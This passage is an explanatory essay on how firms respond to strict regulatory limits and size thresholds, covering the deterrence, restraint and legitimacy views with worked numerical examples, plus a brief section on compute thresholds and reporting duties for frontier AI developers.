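# Regulatory stringency and evasion: how firms respond to strict limits and thresholds, and what this means for frontier AI

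## Strict rules, thresholds and the ways firms get round them

Instead of obeying a strict rule, some firms move the regulated activity to another country, conceal it, or rearrange their business so that the rule no longer applies. Economists and legal scholars have studied these responses in fields including tax, pollution control and labour law, and they disagree about how much strictness itself is to blame.

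In the 2000s, hiring a fiftieth employee brought a French company new duties, including a works council and a profit-sharing scheme. A company with 49 employees and enough work for one more could hire and accept these duties, stay at 49, or hire and still declare 49. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, argue that a significant share of firms misstated their size.

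### What "strict" can mean

People call a rule strict when it requires a lot of each firm, when it applies to many firms, or when inspectors enforce it rigorously. A rule can be strict in one of these ways without the others, and much confusion about evasion comes from failing to distinguish them.

Stringency is how much a rule demands of a firm, and a natural measure of it is the cost of complying. A limit that a factory can meet with a new filter is less stringent than one that requires a new furnace. Stringency is hard to measure across a whole economy. Brunel and Levinson (2016), in *Measuring the Stringency of Environmental Regulations*, list four conceptual obstacles, including multidimensionality (a government sets separate limits for air, water and waste, and no single number sums them up) and industrial composition (a country full of steelworks will spend heavily on pollution control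 even under mild rules). One way round the problem is to look at payrolls. Trebbi and Zhang (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, estimated that firms spent an average of 1.34 percent of their wage bills on compliance work between 2002 and 2014. That figure leaves out equipment and lost business, so it is at best a partial measure of stringency.

Making rules stricter can mean covering fewer risks or firms. An article in the magazine *Regulation* (archived by the Cato Institute) compared an agency that issues one standard a year, cutting one risk by 95 percent, with an agency that issues five, each cutting a different risk by half. If the risks are equally large, the five milder standards remove the equivalent of 2.5 whole risks, while the single strict one removes 0.95. The article was about how many hazardous substances are regulated, but the same arithmetic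 applies to the number of firms.

*Enforcement matters* (Kanbur and Ronconi, 2018) compared labour laws around the world with governments' efforts to enforce them, and found that countries with more stringent laws tend to enforce them less. In a column on the same research, Kanbur and Ronconi contrast Venezuela and Angola, where the law is protective and enforcement is very low, with Canada and New Zealand, where the reverse is true. They also reran an influential set of regressions that critics had used to blame strict labour law for poor labour market outcomes. The link tended to disappear once they controlled for enforcement. Their measures of enforcement (inspectors, inspections and the penalties written in the law) are rough, as they admit, but ranking countries by the letter of the law alone would clearly be misleading.

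Hofmann (2017), writing on international environmental agreements, instead defines stringency as the product of a rule's ambition and its formal tightness, and counts monitoring and enforcement as part of tightness. That definition may suit the study of treaties, but it is awkward for studying why firms evade rules. Some blame demanding rules and others blame weak enforcement, and a measure that multiplies the two can't be used to separate their effects.

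### When a rule is too strict

A rule is too strict if a milder one would prevent more harm, after accounting for how firms respond to each. This test does not depend on who is complaining, which matters because firms will call a rule they dislike too strict.

To illustrate the test, suppose 100 factories each release 100 tonnes of a pollutant a year. A stringent rule requires each to cut 90 tonnes, but the cost is so high that only 40 factories obey, and the rule prevents 3,600 tonnes. A milder rule requires a cut of 60 tonnes, 80 factories obey, and it prevents 4,800. The stringent rule is too strict because the milder one prevents more pollution. Now suppose the government hires more inspectors and 70 factories obey the stringent rule. It prevents 6,300 tonnes, which is more than the milder rule could achieve even if every factory obeyed it. The same rule is no longer too strict, so whether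 a rule is too strict depends on its enforcement as well as its text.

Widespread evasion also doesn't prove that a strict rule prevents less harm than a milder one. In the first version of the example, 60 percent of factories broke the stringent rule. If only 46 percent had done so, the other 54 factories would have cut 90 tonnes each, or 4,860 in total, which is more than under the milder rule. The test also doesn't measure cost, which is a separate question. A rule may prevent more harm than any milder version and still be a bad bargain for society.

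In theory, a stricter standard can lead some polluters to clean up less. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, a review of the economics of enforcement, describes a model by the economist Joseph Kambhu in which a polluter can reduce its fine either by cleaning up or by paying lawyers. A stricter standard raises the potential fine, which makes lawyers a better investment, and firms already in breach clean up less. Heyes points out that such a clear-cut result depends on Kambhu's particular assumptions about the fine. Under other assumptions, a stricter standard still helps, but by less than the regulator hoped.

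### What a firm can do about a rule

A firm can respond to a new rule in at least six ways, including complying and cheating, and most of them are lawful.

| Response | What the firm does | Lawful? |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | Meets the rule and bears the cost | Yes |
| Stop the activity | Gives up the product, process or expansion that brings the rule into play | Yes |
| Relocate | Moves the activity, or withholds a product, so that another jurisdiction's rules apply | Usually |
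| Find a workaround | Keeps the substance of the activity but changes its form so that it falls outside the rule's wording | Usually, unless a court looks through the form |
| Fail to report | Omits or misstates something that the law obliges it to disclose | No |
| Contest the rule | Challenges the rule, or a penalty under it, in court | Yes |

Evasion means breaking a rule and concealing the breach. A French firm that employs 55 people but declares 49 to escape its duties is evading them. Avoidance means legally arranging things so that a rule does not apply, as when a firm stops hiring at 49. A workaround is one form of avoidance, and relocation is normally another. A firm that openly breaks a rule and pays the fine as a cost of doing business is violating the rule but not evading it, because it hides nothing.

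Contesting belongs in the table because many regulatory decisions end up in court. According to Heyes, William Reilly said that this happened to four in five of his decisions when he ran the US Environmental Protection Agency. A legal challenge is a right and sometimes a useful check on a bad rule, but it also delays the outcome, and a firm may value that delay more than the verdict.

The distinction between evasion and avoidance comes from tax law. The glossary to the UK government's *No Safe Havens 2019* (2019) defines evasion as deliberately failing to declare or account for tax owed, which is always illegal, and avoidance as bending the rules to gain an advantage that Parliament never intended. Arnold (2019), in the United Nations handbook *Protecting the Tax Base of Developing Countries*, warns that avoidance is hard to define precisely, that its definition varies between countries,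 and that many ways of paying less tax are unobjectionable. The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, argues in *Tax avoidance and tax evasion* that much so-called avoidance falls in a grey area, where nobody knows whether a scheme is legal until someone challenges it in court. Many countries have responded with general anti-avoidance rules, which let the authorities act against abusive arrangements even where no specific provision covers them.

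The same grey area exists outside tax. *Making Things Stick* (Heyes, 1998) describes large American companies that moved their environmentally risky work into separate subsidiaries with few assets, to shield the parent from ruinous fines and lawsuits. This looks like ordinary corporate structuring, but a court may decide that the subsidiary is a ploy and hold the parent liable. When Heyes wrote, there had been too few cases to predict how often courts would do so.

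Two harder examples test the definitions.

The first is a product redesigned to fall just below a limit. Imagine a rule that bans paint with more than 5 percent of a toxic solvent, and a manufacturer that reformulates its paint from 8 percent to 4.9. It has cut the solvent to a level the law permits. That is compliance, however grudging, and if 4.9 percent is still dangerous then the fault lies with the limit. Now imagine that the manufacturer makes up the difference with a chemical cousin of the solvent, equally toxic, which the rule doesn't name. The paint passes the same test and harms the painter just as much, and this is a workaround. What separates the cases is whether the harm fell along with the measured number. An inspector who measures only the number will not see the difference. (If the paint really contains 8 percent and the label gives 4.9, the case stops being hard. That is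 evasion.)

A firm may also choose never to offer a product in the regulated market. This breaks no rule, so it is not evasion, but it is relocation if the firm held the product back because of the rule. Whether it defeats the rule depends on where the harm falls. If lawmakers wanted to keep a dangerous toy away from their own country's children, a manufacturer that sells it only elsewhere has done what they wanted. If they were worried about a gas that warms the whole planet, the same decision may achieve nothing, and the regulator has lost whatever influence it had over the firm. There is also little evidence of why a product is absent. The firm may have feared the rule or expected poor sales, and a company with a grievance against the regulator has an obvious reason to blame the rule.

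### Why a threshold differs from a limit

When a limit applies to everyone, exceeding it is unlawful. A threshold is a level of staff, market value, computing operations or some other measure above which extra duties apply, and a firm can lawfully be on either side of it. A factory that keeps its emissions below a limit is complying with the rule, but the extra duties simply don't apply to a firm below a size threshold.

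The incentive differs too, because the cost jumps at a threshold. Suppose each additional employee adds €5,000 a year to a firm's profit, and the duties that begin at 50 employees cost €60,000 a year. Hiring the fiftieth employee then loses the firm €55,000 a year, and it recovers the full cost of the duties only when it reaches 61 employees. A firm that would otherwise have 55 employees does better to stop at 49, while one that would have 80 still gains by crossing the threshold. Across many such firms, this produces bunching, an excess of firms just below the threshold relative to a smooth distribution, and leaves few firms just above it.

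How firms respond to a threshold depends on whether the cost of crossing it is one-off or continuing, as well as on how large it is. Gourio and Roys (2014), in *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*, model the French duties as a one-off cost when a firm first reaches 50 employees, plus a continuing charge on its payroll while it stays above that size. The one-off cost discourages firms from crossing the first time, but a firm that has already paid it cannot recover it by shrinking. The continuing charge gives the firm a reason to look every year for a way to get below the threshold.

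Lawmakers accept these distortions because thresholds exempt small firms from rules they would struggle to comply with. Trebbi and Zhang find that in American workplaces, the share of wages spent on compliance rises with workplace size up to about 500 employees, then falls. They say the rise is consistent with rules that apply only above certain sizes, but also with small firms complying less because regulators are less likely to notice them. When they separated the two effects, the requirements mattered more than enforcement.

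### Thresholds and reporting duties in AI law

Lawmakers have also turned to thresholds for frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models at any given time. A compute threshold places extra duties on a developer whose model was trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). Compute is an attractive measure because it can be counted, whereas there is not yet an agreed way to measure how dangerous a model is. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, describe the threshold in a vetoed Californian bill as a rough proxy for the next generation of models. They accept proxies in general, but they think this one is a poor guide to capability and warn that developers may have an incentive to keep models just below the threshold. They would prefer a trigger tied to the company, such as its yearly spending on AI research.

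A reporting duty is a legal obligation to tell an authority or the public about a model, a risk assessment or an incident. Reporting duties are attractive in AI because governments know so little about it. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that, for now, perhaps the chief task of frontier regulation is to help policymakers and the public understand the risks. Such duties are not new. Heyes cites a 1990 finding that American state agencies required 84 percent of water polluters to report on themselves. He notes that self-reporting complicates a firm's choices, because it must decide both what to do and what to say about it.

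### Three views of evasion

On the deterrence view, firms evade a rule when the expected penalty (the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty if caught) is lower than the cost of obeying, so the remedy is better enforcement. On the restraint view, where enforcement can't be strengthened enough, a stricter rule may protect less than a milder one because so many firms stop complying. On the legitimacy view, firms mostly obey rules that they consider fair and that come from an authority they believe is entitled to make them, and they evade rules they consider arbitrary, even when the penalties are the same.

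Heyes reports that American environmental regulators rarely pursued the violators they found, and that the penalties they did seek were small compared with the cost of compliance, yet firms complied much of the time. Supporters of the deterrence view will look for penalties that nobody counted, such as lost customers, while supporters of the legitimacy view will suspect that firms weren't weighing penalties against costs at all. The restraint view has its own dispute over penalties. Jones (1989) showed in *Standard setting with incomplete enforcement revisited* that the case for a milder standard depends on how the fine changes with the size of the breach. Assessing all three views requires evidence on whether strict rules change what firms do or only what they declare, and on how many of the firms that threaten to leave really go.

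## The deterrence view: firms evade when enforcement is weak

On the deterrence view, breaking a rule is a business decision. Even managers who are no more dishonest than most can choose to evade if they treat a fine as just another cost.

The deterrence view comes from the American economist Gary Becker. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1968) assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and money on something else. He thought the ordinary economics of choice could explain crime without theories about upbringing, disenchantment with society or skull shape, because differences in costs and benefits were enough to account for why some people become criminals. He meant the theory to cover all violations, including tax evasion and white-collar crime, so economists could apply it to companies with few changes.

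### The decision rule

Suppose an offence brings in Y, the chance of conviction is p and the fine is f. Becker wrote the expected value of the offence as

EU = pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

where U converts money into satisfaction, or "utility". The first term is the case in which the offender pays the fine, and the second is the case in which he gets away with it. For someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk, only the average outcome matters, and the offence pays when Y is greater than p × f.

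A firm's gain from breaking a rule is the money it saves by not complying. In the version that Heyes gives for companies, a firm that maximises profit and is indifferent to risk complies if and only if compliance costs no more than the expected penalty. Evasion also involves hiding the breach, which costs something too, so the full rule is that a firm complies when

cost of complying ≤ (chance of detection × fine) + cost of concealment.

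A stricter rule raises the left side of this inequality and leaves the right side unchanged. Heyes observes that as American environmental rules became more stringent, firms had more incentive to break them and more enforcement was needed. Administrative actions under six major environmental statutes rose from 864 in 1982 to 3,885 in 1988. Deterrence theorists therefore accept that stricter rules give firms more reason to evade, but expect enforcement to determine whether they do.

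### An example with 100 firms

In a hypothetical example, 100 firms all cause the same kind of harm. Fifty can prevent it for 1 per unit and the other fifty for 2, perhaps because their plants are older. The law requires each firm to prevent 8 units. The fine for a breach is 80, the chance of detection is 0.1, and hiding a breach costs 3.

Evading costs a firm 0.1 × 80 + 3, or 11. The low-cost firms can comply for 8, so they do. Complying would cost the high-cost firms 16, so they evade and prevent no harm. The rule prevents 50 × 8 = 400 units of harm, half of what the lawmakers intended.

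Now the regulator hires more inspectors, and the chance of detection rises to 0.3. Evading costs 0.3 × 80 + 3, or 27, which is more than either group would pay to comply. All 100 firms obey and the rule prevents 800 units. The standard hasn't changed, and neither have the firms' costs or their managers' morals. Someone who looked only at the first situation might have concluded that 8 units was too much to ask of the high-cost firms. (What happens if the regulator changes the standard instead is a matter for the restraint view.)

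The firms that evade are the ones for which compliance is expensive. Davidson, Martin and Wilson (2012), in *Pigou, Becker and the Regulation of Punishment-Proof Firms*, build their model on the same pattern. So a regulator who sees half an industry disobeying can't infer that the other half would disobey too if the rule became slightly harder to meet, because that depends on how close each firm is to the point where it would stop complying.

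### Why not just raise the fine?

Inspectors cost money. Heyes cites a 1986 estimate by Mark Cohen that preventing one more gallon of oil from spilling into American waters cost $5.50, of which $1.52 went on extra Coast Guard patrols. Stigler argued in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974) that a society should aim for as much compliance as it believes it can afford, which is normally less than full compliance.

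Raising fines looks much cheaper, because an agency can do it without hiring anybody. Stigler equated a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine, as a first approximation, with a punishment of $100. In the earlier example, the regulator could have left the chance of detection at 0.1 and raised the fine to 240. The expected penalty would have been 24, the same as with a fine of 80 and three times the chance of detection.

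Becker put the trade-off in a formula for the total loss that offences impose on society:

L = D(O) + C(p, O) + bpfO

Here O is the number of offences, D is the net harm they do, C is the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the last term is the social cost of punishing them. b is large for prison sentences, which are expensive, and about zero for fines, which only transfer money. If offenders are indifferent to risk, society loses least when p is close to zero and f is very large.

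Governments rarely do this, and Davidson and colleagues note that economists sometimes call the mismatch the "Becker conundrum". Becker offered two reasons for restraint. Judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very heavy. Offenders may also like risk, in which case a rare but enormous fine deters them less than a moderate and likely one. He cited American data on seven serious crimes, including murder and burglary, in which the chance of conviction usually mattered more than the length of the sentence. There is little reason to assume, though, that company boards have the same attitude to risk as people who commit these crimes.

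Inspectors also make mistakes. According to Heyes, the risk of punishing an innocent firm is one of the strongest arguments against extreme penalties. Firms that face this risk may cut pollution well below the legal limit to be safe, or leave the industry.

### When a firm can't pay

A fine can't take more than a firm owns. In the example, with a detection probability of 0.1, the high-cost firms comply only if the fine is at least 130. If each has assets of 100, its expected penalty is at most 10, which is less than the 13 it saves by evading, so it goes on evading however large a fine the law prescribes. Economists call such a firm "judgment-proof". Some large companies deliberately set up their risky subsidiaries this way. The law often caps fines too. Heyes quotes the economist Winston Harrington as saying that most American states limited the size of environmental penalties, and that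 severe penalties might seem capricious and unfair if regulators seldom used them.

On the deterrence view, the simplest remedy is more inspection. With the fine capped at 100, a detection chance of 0.13 raises the cost of evading to 16, and the high-cost firms comply. A ceiling on fines therefore makes inspection more important, and a regulator with both a low ceiling and few inspectors can do little to deter evasion.

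Another answer is to punish individuals. Becker argued that where the harm exceeds an offender's resources, courts have to supplement fines with prison or other penalties. When the offender is a company, courts can imprison only the people in it, such as its managers. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992), in *The Structure of Penalties in Environmental Enforcement*, reported that American environmental penalties had increasingly targeted employees and corporate officers over the previous decade.

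Davidson and colleagues argue that fines large enough to bankrupt an evader also hurt its honest competitors. Investors lose money when an evader goes bankrupt, and because they can't tell in advance which firms are evading, they charge every firm in the industry more for capital. In the researchers' model, the government should inspect often and keep fines at a level firms can pay if inspection is cheap, but ruinous fines may still be the better choice if inspection is expensive, despite the damage to the capital market.

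### When heavier fines pay for better hiding

The 100-firm example assumes that every evader spends 3 on concealment and no more. But a heavier fine makes it worth spending more to escape it. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, modelled offenders who can pay to reduce their chance of getting caught, and showed that the highest possible fine is then not necessarily the best one. (Malik calls this spending "avoidance", but it is unlike lawful tax avoidance, because the offender has already broken the rule.)

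Suppose a firm in the example can cut its chance of detection from 0.1 to 0.02 by spending 10 on concealment instead of 3. At a fine of 80, this isn't worthwhile, because careful evasion costs 11.6 and ordinary evasion costs 11. At a fine of 240, ordinary evasion costs 27, but careful evasion costs only 0.02 × 240 + 10, or 14.8, which is less than the 16 that a high-cost firm would pay to comply. The same firms therefore evade after the regulator triples the fine, and they are harder to find.

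More frequent inspections have the same problem. If the regulator keeps the fine at 80 and raises the chance of detection to 0.3, careful concealment cuts that chance to 0.06, and evading costs 14.8, as before. So the full compliance in the original example depended on firms having no better way to hide.

Heyes describes how this might happen in pollution control. A factory can add clean but useless equipment, so that an inspector who samples a few outlets is less likely to find the illegal one. In the United States, where inspectors must begin outside the perimeter fence, a factory can also buy more land to keep them at a distance. In Heyes's 1993 model, more frequent inspections or stiffer penalties could push firms towards such measures and even worsen pollution, while more thorough inspections pushed them towards plants that were easier to inspect. He advised inspecting less often but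 more thoroughly than the standard theory recommends.

The example supports his view. If inspections are thorough enough that careful concealment only halves the chance of detection, from 0.3 to 0.15, careful evasion costs 0.15 × 80 + 10 = 22, and all the firms comply.

The economist Eric Langlais extended Malik's model and found that the highest possible fine is still best whenever offenders' efforts to hide respond more to the frequency of punishment than to its severity. In the same model, though, harsher policies lead to fewer arrests and possibly to more offences. In the 100-firm example, a fine of 300 would raise the cost of even careful evasion to 16, so the high-cost firms would comply. But this holds only if the firms can pay the fine, which a firm with assets of 100 could not.

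Imprisoning managers doesn't avoid the problem either. Becker expected high earners to spend more on planning, good lawyers, appeals and even bribery when an offence carried a prison term, because they would lose more if convicted.

Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013) modelled companies that fix prices and can spend money to avoid detection. In their model, a higher fine led companies to hide better, which reduced their risk of discovery and let them overcharge customers by more. This perverse effect appeared only where the authorities ran a leniency programme, which reduces the punishment of cartel members who confess. The result is a theoretical prediction, and applying it to industries without such a programme would be rash.

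### Why a flat fine can leave the worst breaches alone

A firm that decides to break a rule must also decide by how much. If the fine is the same for every breach, a firm that will fall short by one unit may as well fall short by eight. Stigler's example was a thief who loses his hand for stealing five dollars and so might as well steal $5,000. A flat fine provides no marginal deterrence, which is the extra discouragement a penalty gives to a larger offence over a smaller one.

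Heyes explains that the level of penalties affects whether a firm breaks a pollution limit, but the size of any breach depends only on how fast the penalty rises with each extra unit of pollution. Heavier fines can therefore lead to larger breaches if they rise more slowly.

As a remedy, Stigler proposed that expected penalties should rise with expected gains, so that an offender never profits by choosing the larger offence. This can mean lowering some fines. In the earlier example of high-cost firms, the chance of detection is 0.1, ordinary concealment costs 3, and no firm can pay more than 100. Under a flat fine of 100, these firms prevent nothing, because evading costs 13 and complying fully costs 16. Suppose the regulator reduces the fine to 15 for firms that fall short by 4 units or fewer, and keeps it at 100 for the rest. A high-cost firm can then prevent 4 units for 8, face an expected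 fine of 1.5 and spend 3 on concealment. The total is 12.5, which is less than the cost of either evading entirely or complying fully.

The low-cost firms still comply in full, because full compliance costs them 8 and stopping halfway would cost 8.5. The rule now prevents 600 units instead of 400, even though the regulator has lowered one fine without raising any other.

But the margin for error is small. If the fine for lesser breaches were 5 instead of 15, stopping halfway would cost the low-cost firms 7.5, so they would stop halfway too. All 100 firms would then prevent 4 units each, and the total would be back at 400. To grade penalties well, a regulator needs a fair idea of what compliance costs the firms, and they have a strong incentive to exaggerate it.

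### The Harrington paradox

The high compliance of American polluters despite small penalties is also a problem for the theory. *Monitoring and Enforcement of Environmental Policy* (Cohen 1998) reports that the Environmental Protection Agency's median administrative fine in 1995 was between $5,000 and $10,000, and that inspections were often limited. Yet it also reports average compliance of about 75 percent in the pulp and paper industry between 1982 and 1985. Economists call this the Harrington paradox, after Winston Harrington, who offered an explanation in 1988.

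Harrington's explanation was targeted inspection. In a simple version that Cohen describes, the regulator divides firms into those that passed their last inspection and those that failed it, and treats the second group more severely, for example by inspecting it more often. A firm then has a reason to comply beyond avoiding that year's fine, because it wants to stay out of the second group or get back out of it.

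In the example of the 100 firms, suppose inspectors make no mistakes and visit each firm in the lenient group with a chance of 0.1 each year, and each firm in the strict group with a chance of 0.15. The fine is 80 in both groups, and a firm leaves the strict group by passing an inspection. A high-cost firm in the lenient group evades, because evading costs 11 and complying costs 16. In the strict group evading costs 15, so a firm that thought only about the current year would evade there too. But if it complies, it has a 15 percent chance each year of returning to the lenient group, where it can save 5 a year by evading, for ten years on average before inspectors catch it again. Unless the firm cares very little about the future, that prospect is worth more than the 1 it gives up by complying.

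High-cost firms therefore evade while they are in the lenient group and comply while they are in the strict one. They spend about 40 percent of their time in the strict group, so at any moment around 20 of the 50 are complying, along with all the low-cost firms. Compliance by these 70 of the 100 firms prevents 560 units of harm instead of 400, with about 11 inspections a year instead of 10. In every year, evading costs the high-cost firms less than the 16 they would pay to comply.

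This defence of the deterrence view is ingenious but rests on strong assumptions. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that Harrington's results may not hold if firms differ or the regulator does not know their costs. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the model in a laboratory, where participants moved between two groups with different inspection rates and fines. Participants' compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts. Cason and Gangadharan could explain the gap by assuming that people calculate imperfectly. Under that assumption, enforcement can still deter violations, but responses would be less precise than those in the example.

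The model in *Regulatory Dealing* explains the same facts differently. In it, an agency may tolerate breaches in some contexts to obtain more compliance in others, so a regulator that seldom punishes the violations it finds could be bargaining rather than neglecting its job.

A deterrence theorist can also question whether the penalties are as small as they look. Cohen cites a survey in which small producers of hazardous waste greatly overestimated their chance of a government inspection, and evidence that customers and investors may also punish polluters. The fines a regulator collects are also a poor measure of how much it deters, because if inspections are frequent enough, everyone may comply and the regulator may collect nothing.

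The reported compliance rates may also be unreliable. Officials generally count a firm as compliant until an inspector shows otherwise, so a regulator that inspects less may report more compliance, as Heyes notes. Cohen and Heyes both write that a 1979 audit by the US General Accounting Office found many supposedly compliant air polluters breaking the rules, but they disagree on how many. Cohen writes that 200 of 921 were really compliant, about 22 percent, while Heyes gives a figure of 3 percent. If the true rates were close to either figure, much of the paradox would disappear, because the firms would have been evading all along.

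The targeted inspection reply leads to predictions that others can test, as Cason and Gangadharan did. The appeal to unseen penalties is weaker unless someone measures them, because a large enough guess about lost customers or imagined inspections would explain any level of compliance. Cohen raises the possibility that managers may also comply because they think it right. Becker's formula can account for this only by counting a clear conscience as a benefit.

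## The restraint view: a stricter rule can protect less

On the restraint view, a regulator that can neither hire more inspectors nor raise fines should sometimes make the standard milder. The economists W. Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser made this case in 1979. As Jones summarises their advice, an agency that lacks the resources to secure full compliance should, in most circumstances, choose a less stringent standard than it would if it had them. The argument holds even if every firm simply compares costs, as in Becker's theory, though managers may also resent a rule they find unreasonable.

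### Why tightening a rule can backfire

The argument assumes that the regulator has limited enforcement resources and cannot change them when it writes the rule. This is often realistic. Viscusi (1986), in *The Structure and Enforcement of Job Safety Regulation*, reported that budget cuts had reduced the staff of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) by over 20 percent from its peak. Yet most of OSHA's safety rules still came from the roughly 4,000 standards it issued shortly after it began work.

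Viscusi and Zeckhauser also assumed a flat fine, which gives a firm no reason to comply partially if it finds full compliance too expensive.

Firms also differ in how much compliance costs them, so as the standard rises they stop complying one after another, starting with those whose costs are highest. If their costs were all the same, they would all stop at the same point, and the regulator could set the standard just below it.

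Under these assumptions, a tighter standard has two opposite effects. If N firms comply with a standard of s units, the rule prevents s × N units of harm. Raising the standard by one unit gains one unit from each firm that still complies but loses all s units from each firm that stops, so each firm that drops out is a bigger loss when the rule is already strict.

In the 100-firm example, with the chance of detection fixed at 0.1, evading costs 11. Under a standard of 5 units, complying costs the low-cost firms 5 and the high-cost firms 10, so every firm complies and the rule prevents 500 units. Under a standard of 8, complying costs the high-cost firms more than evading, so only the low-cost firms comply and the rule prevents 400 units. Under a standard of 12, complying costs every firm more than evading, so the rule prevents nothing.

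The total doesn't fall steadily between these points, because the example has only two kinds of firm. A standard of 10 also prevents 500 units, since the low-cost firms still obey it. If costs instead ranged evenly from 1 to 2 per unit, all the firms would comply up to a standard of 5.5, and each further unit of strictness would reduce the total by 100. Raising the standard from 6 to 7, for instance, would make about 57 firms each prevent one more unit, but about 26 firms that had been preventing 6 units each would stop complying. If costs ranged evenly from 0 to 2, the total would stay at 550 however strict the standard became, because the gains and losses would cancel out. So even with a lump-sum fine, whether tightening the standard reduces the total depends on how many firms are close to no longer complying.

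In this example, a strict rule at worst has no effect, but in practice it can do harm if firms that break it switch to something more dangerous than what they did before. Cohen cites a 1998 estimate by the economist Hilary Sigman that illegal dumping of used oil would increase significantly if the law banned legal disposal and required people to reuse or recycle the oil. Dumping is more hazardous than the legal disposal it would replace, so whether total harm rises depends on how much of the remaining oil people recycle.

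A stricter standard can also achieve the same reduction at a lower cost. In the example, standards of 5 and 10 both prevent 500 units, but under the milder one the high-cost firms do half the work and compliance costs 750. Under the stricter one the low-cost firms do all of it for 500, and the evaders spend another 150 on concealment, so the net saving is 100. *The Social Cost of Uniform Regulatory Standards* builds on this kind of self-selection. When enforcement is imperfect, the firms with the highest costs don't comply, which weakens the criticism that uniform standards are wasteful because they make every firm comply whatever it costs. The paper also argues that an enforcement agency will probably care more about the benefits of compliance than about its costs, and that a legislature can correct for this by limiting the agency's budget. If so, the shortage of inspectors may be deliberate.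 The firms that obey the law, however, bear the whole cost of cleaning up.

### The shape of the penalty

Jones's objection concerns the lump-sum fine. Suppose instead that a firm expects to pay 1.5 for each unit it falls short of the standard, and that concealment is free. Prevention costs a low-cost firm 1 per unit, so it prevents as many units as the standard requires. A high-cost firm would have to spend 2 per unit to avoid a fine of 1.5, so it prevents nothing under any standard. Standards of 5, 8 and 12 now prevent 250, 400 and 600 units. Tightening the standard no longer reduces prevention, because the high-cost firms were already preventing nothing and the low-cost firms never have a reason to stop. Their penalty for evading grows along with their cost of complying.

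According to Harford (1987), a firm facing a fine of this kind cleans up until the cost of removing one more unit equals the fine on that unit. The standard doesn't affect this calculation, so a stricter one doesn't change how much violators pollute and affects only the firms that comply.

If the penalty rises faster than the size of the breach, a stricter standard makes even violators clean up more. Arguedas (2008), in *To Comply or Not To Comply?*, derives this from a model of a single polluting firm. The tighter standard increases the firm's shortfall, which raises the penalty for the next unit of pollution. In the 100-firm example, suppose the expected penalty is a quarter of the square of the shortfall, so a firm two units short expects to pay 1 and a firm four units short expects to pay 4. A low-cost firm stops cleaning up when it is two units short, and a high-cost firm when it is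 four short. All 100 firms break all three standards, but the standards still prevent 200, 500 and 900 units of pollution, from loosest to strictest.

The table gives the units of harm prevented under each kind of penalty. The third row adds a ceiling to Jones's case.

| Expected penalty | Standard of 5 | Standard of 8 | Standard of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same for every breach | 500 | 400 | 0 |
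| 1.5 per unit of shortfall | 250 | 400 | 600 |
| 1.5 per unit, up to a maximum of 10 | 250 | 400 | 0 |
| A quarter of the square of the shortfall | 200 | 500 | 900 |

The ceiling represents judgment-proof firms, which have assets of 100 and can't pay more than that in fines. Under a standard of 12, even a low-cost firm of this kind would evade completely rather than spend 12 on complying. When a breach is so large that the firm can't pay the full fine, the fine works like a lump sum, and the argument for restraint applies again. Jones's objection is therefore strongest for large companies that can pay what they owe.

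Jones reviewed American inspection and penalty policies and found that they vary, as do the expected penalties. For the environmental statutes that were recent in 1989, she concluded that agencies should compensate for insufficient resources by making standards more stringent, the opposite of what Viscusi and Zeckhauser had advised.

Arguedas describes penalties under the US Clean Water Act as a mixture of a "gravity" component, which depends on the degree of the breach, and a "non-gravity" component, which reflects factors such as the violator's finances and illegal profits. In examples from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the non-gravity component made up between about 3 and 84 percent of the total. Arguedas treats this component as a fixed sum, which would make some penalties close to Viscusi and Zeckhauser's lump sum and others close to Jones's case. But the profit from a breach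 normally grows with its size, so even the 84 percent penalty may be less like a lump sum than this treatment implies.

### Lawyers, prosecutions and bribes

*Regulatory standards, noncompliance and enforcement* (Kambhu 1989) models polluters who pay lawyers instead of cleaning up. Heyes (1994) explains that these lawyers negotiate a lower penalty after the regulator has caught the firm.

The 100-firm example changes if firms can hire a lawyer who charges 35 and halves any fine. Only one violator in ten needs the lawyer, so the average cost is 3.5 per violator. With the penalty in the last row of the table and a standard of 5, a high-cost firm's cheapest option is to prevent one unit without using the lawyer, for a total cost of 6. Under a standard of 8, preventing four units without the lawyer would cost it 12, while preventing nothing and relying on the lawyer costs 11.5, so it prevents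 nothing. The low-cost firms still find it cheaper to clean up than to use the lawyer. Total prevention therefore rises from 200 to 300 under the stricter standard, but without the lawyer it would have risen to 500. This is a weaker result than a rule that backfires overall, but it may be more common.

Prosecution also costs the regulator money. Garvie and Keeler (1994), in *Incomplete enforcement with endogenous regulatory choice*, point out that Viscusi and Zeckhauser, like Jones, let the penalty depend only on what the firm does. In practice an agency has to document the breach, negotiate and go to court, and the same budget has to pay for inspections. This strengthens the case for restraint, because a stricter standard that turns 50 more firms into violators also gives the agency 50 more potential cases. The agency may then have to inspect less or prosecute less thoroughly, which would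 lower the expected penalty.

Another of Garvie and Keeler's results weakens the case for restraint. In their model, a regulator that wants to minimise violations generally devotes more effort to the firms with higher costs. Suppose the regulator in the 100-firm example can tell the two groups apart. It sets a standard of 7, inspects each low-cost firm with a chance of 0.05 and each high-cost firm with a chance of 0.14, and keeps the flat fine of 80 and the concealment cost of 3. Evading costs the low-cost firms 7 and the high-cost firms 14.2, while complying costs them 7 and 14, so all of them comply. The rule prevents 700 units with 9.5 inspections a year. With a uniform chance of 0.1, the regulator carried out 10 inspections and could prevent no more than 550 units under any standard. Some of the apparent need for restraint therefore comes from inspecting every firm equally often. But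 the regulator has to know which firms have high costs, and those firms have good reason to complain that it treats them unfairly.

Immordino and Pagano (2003), in *Legal Standards, Enforcement and Corruption*, let the government choose how much enforcement to buy. In their model, firms obey a standard s if

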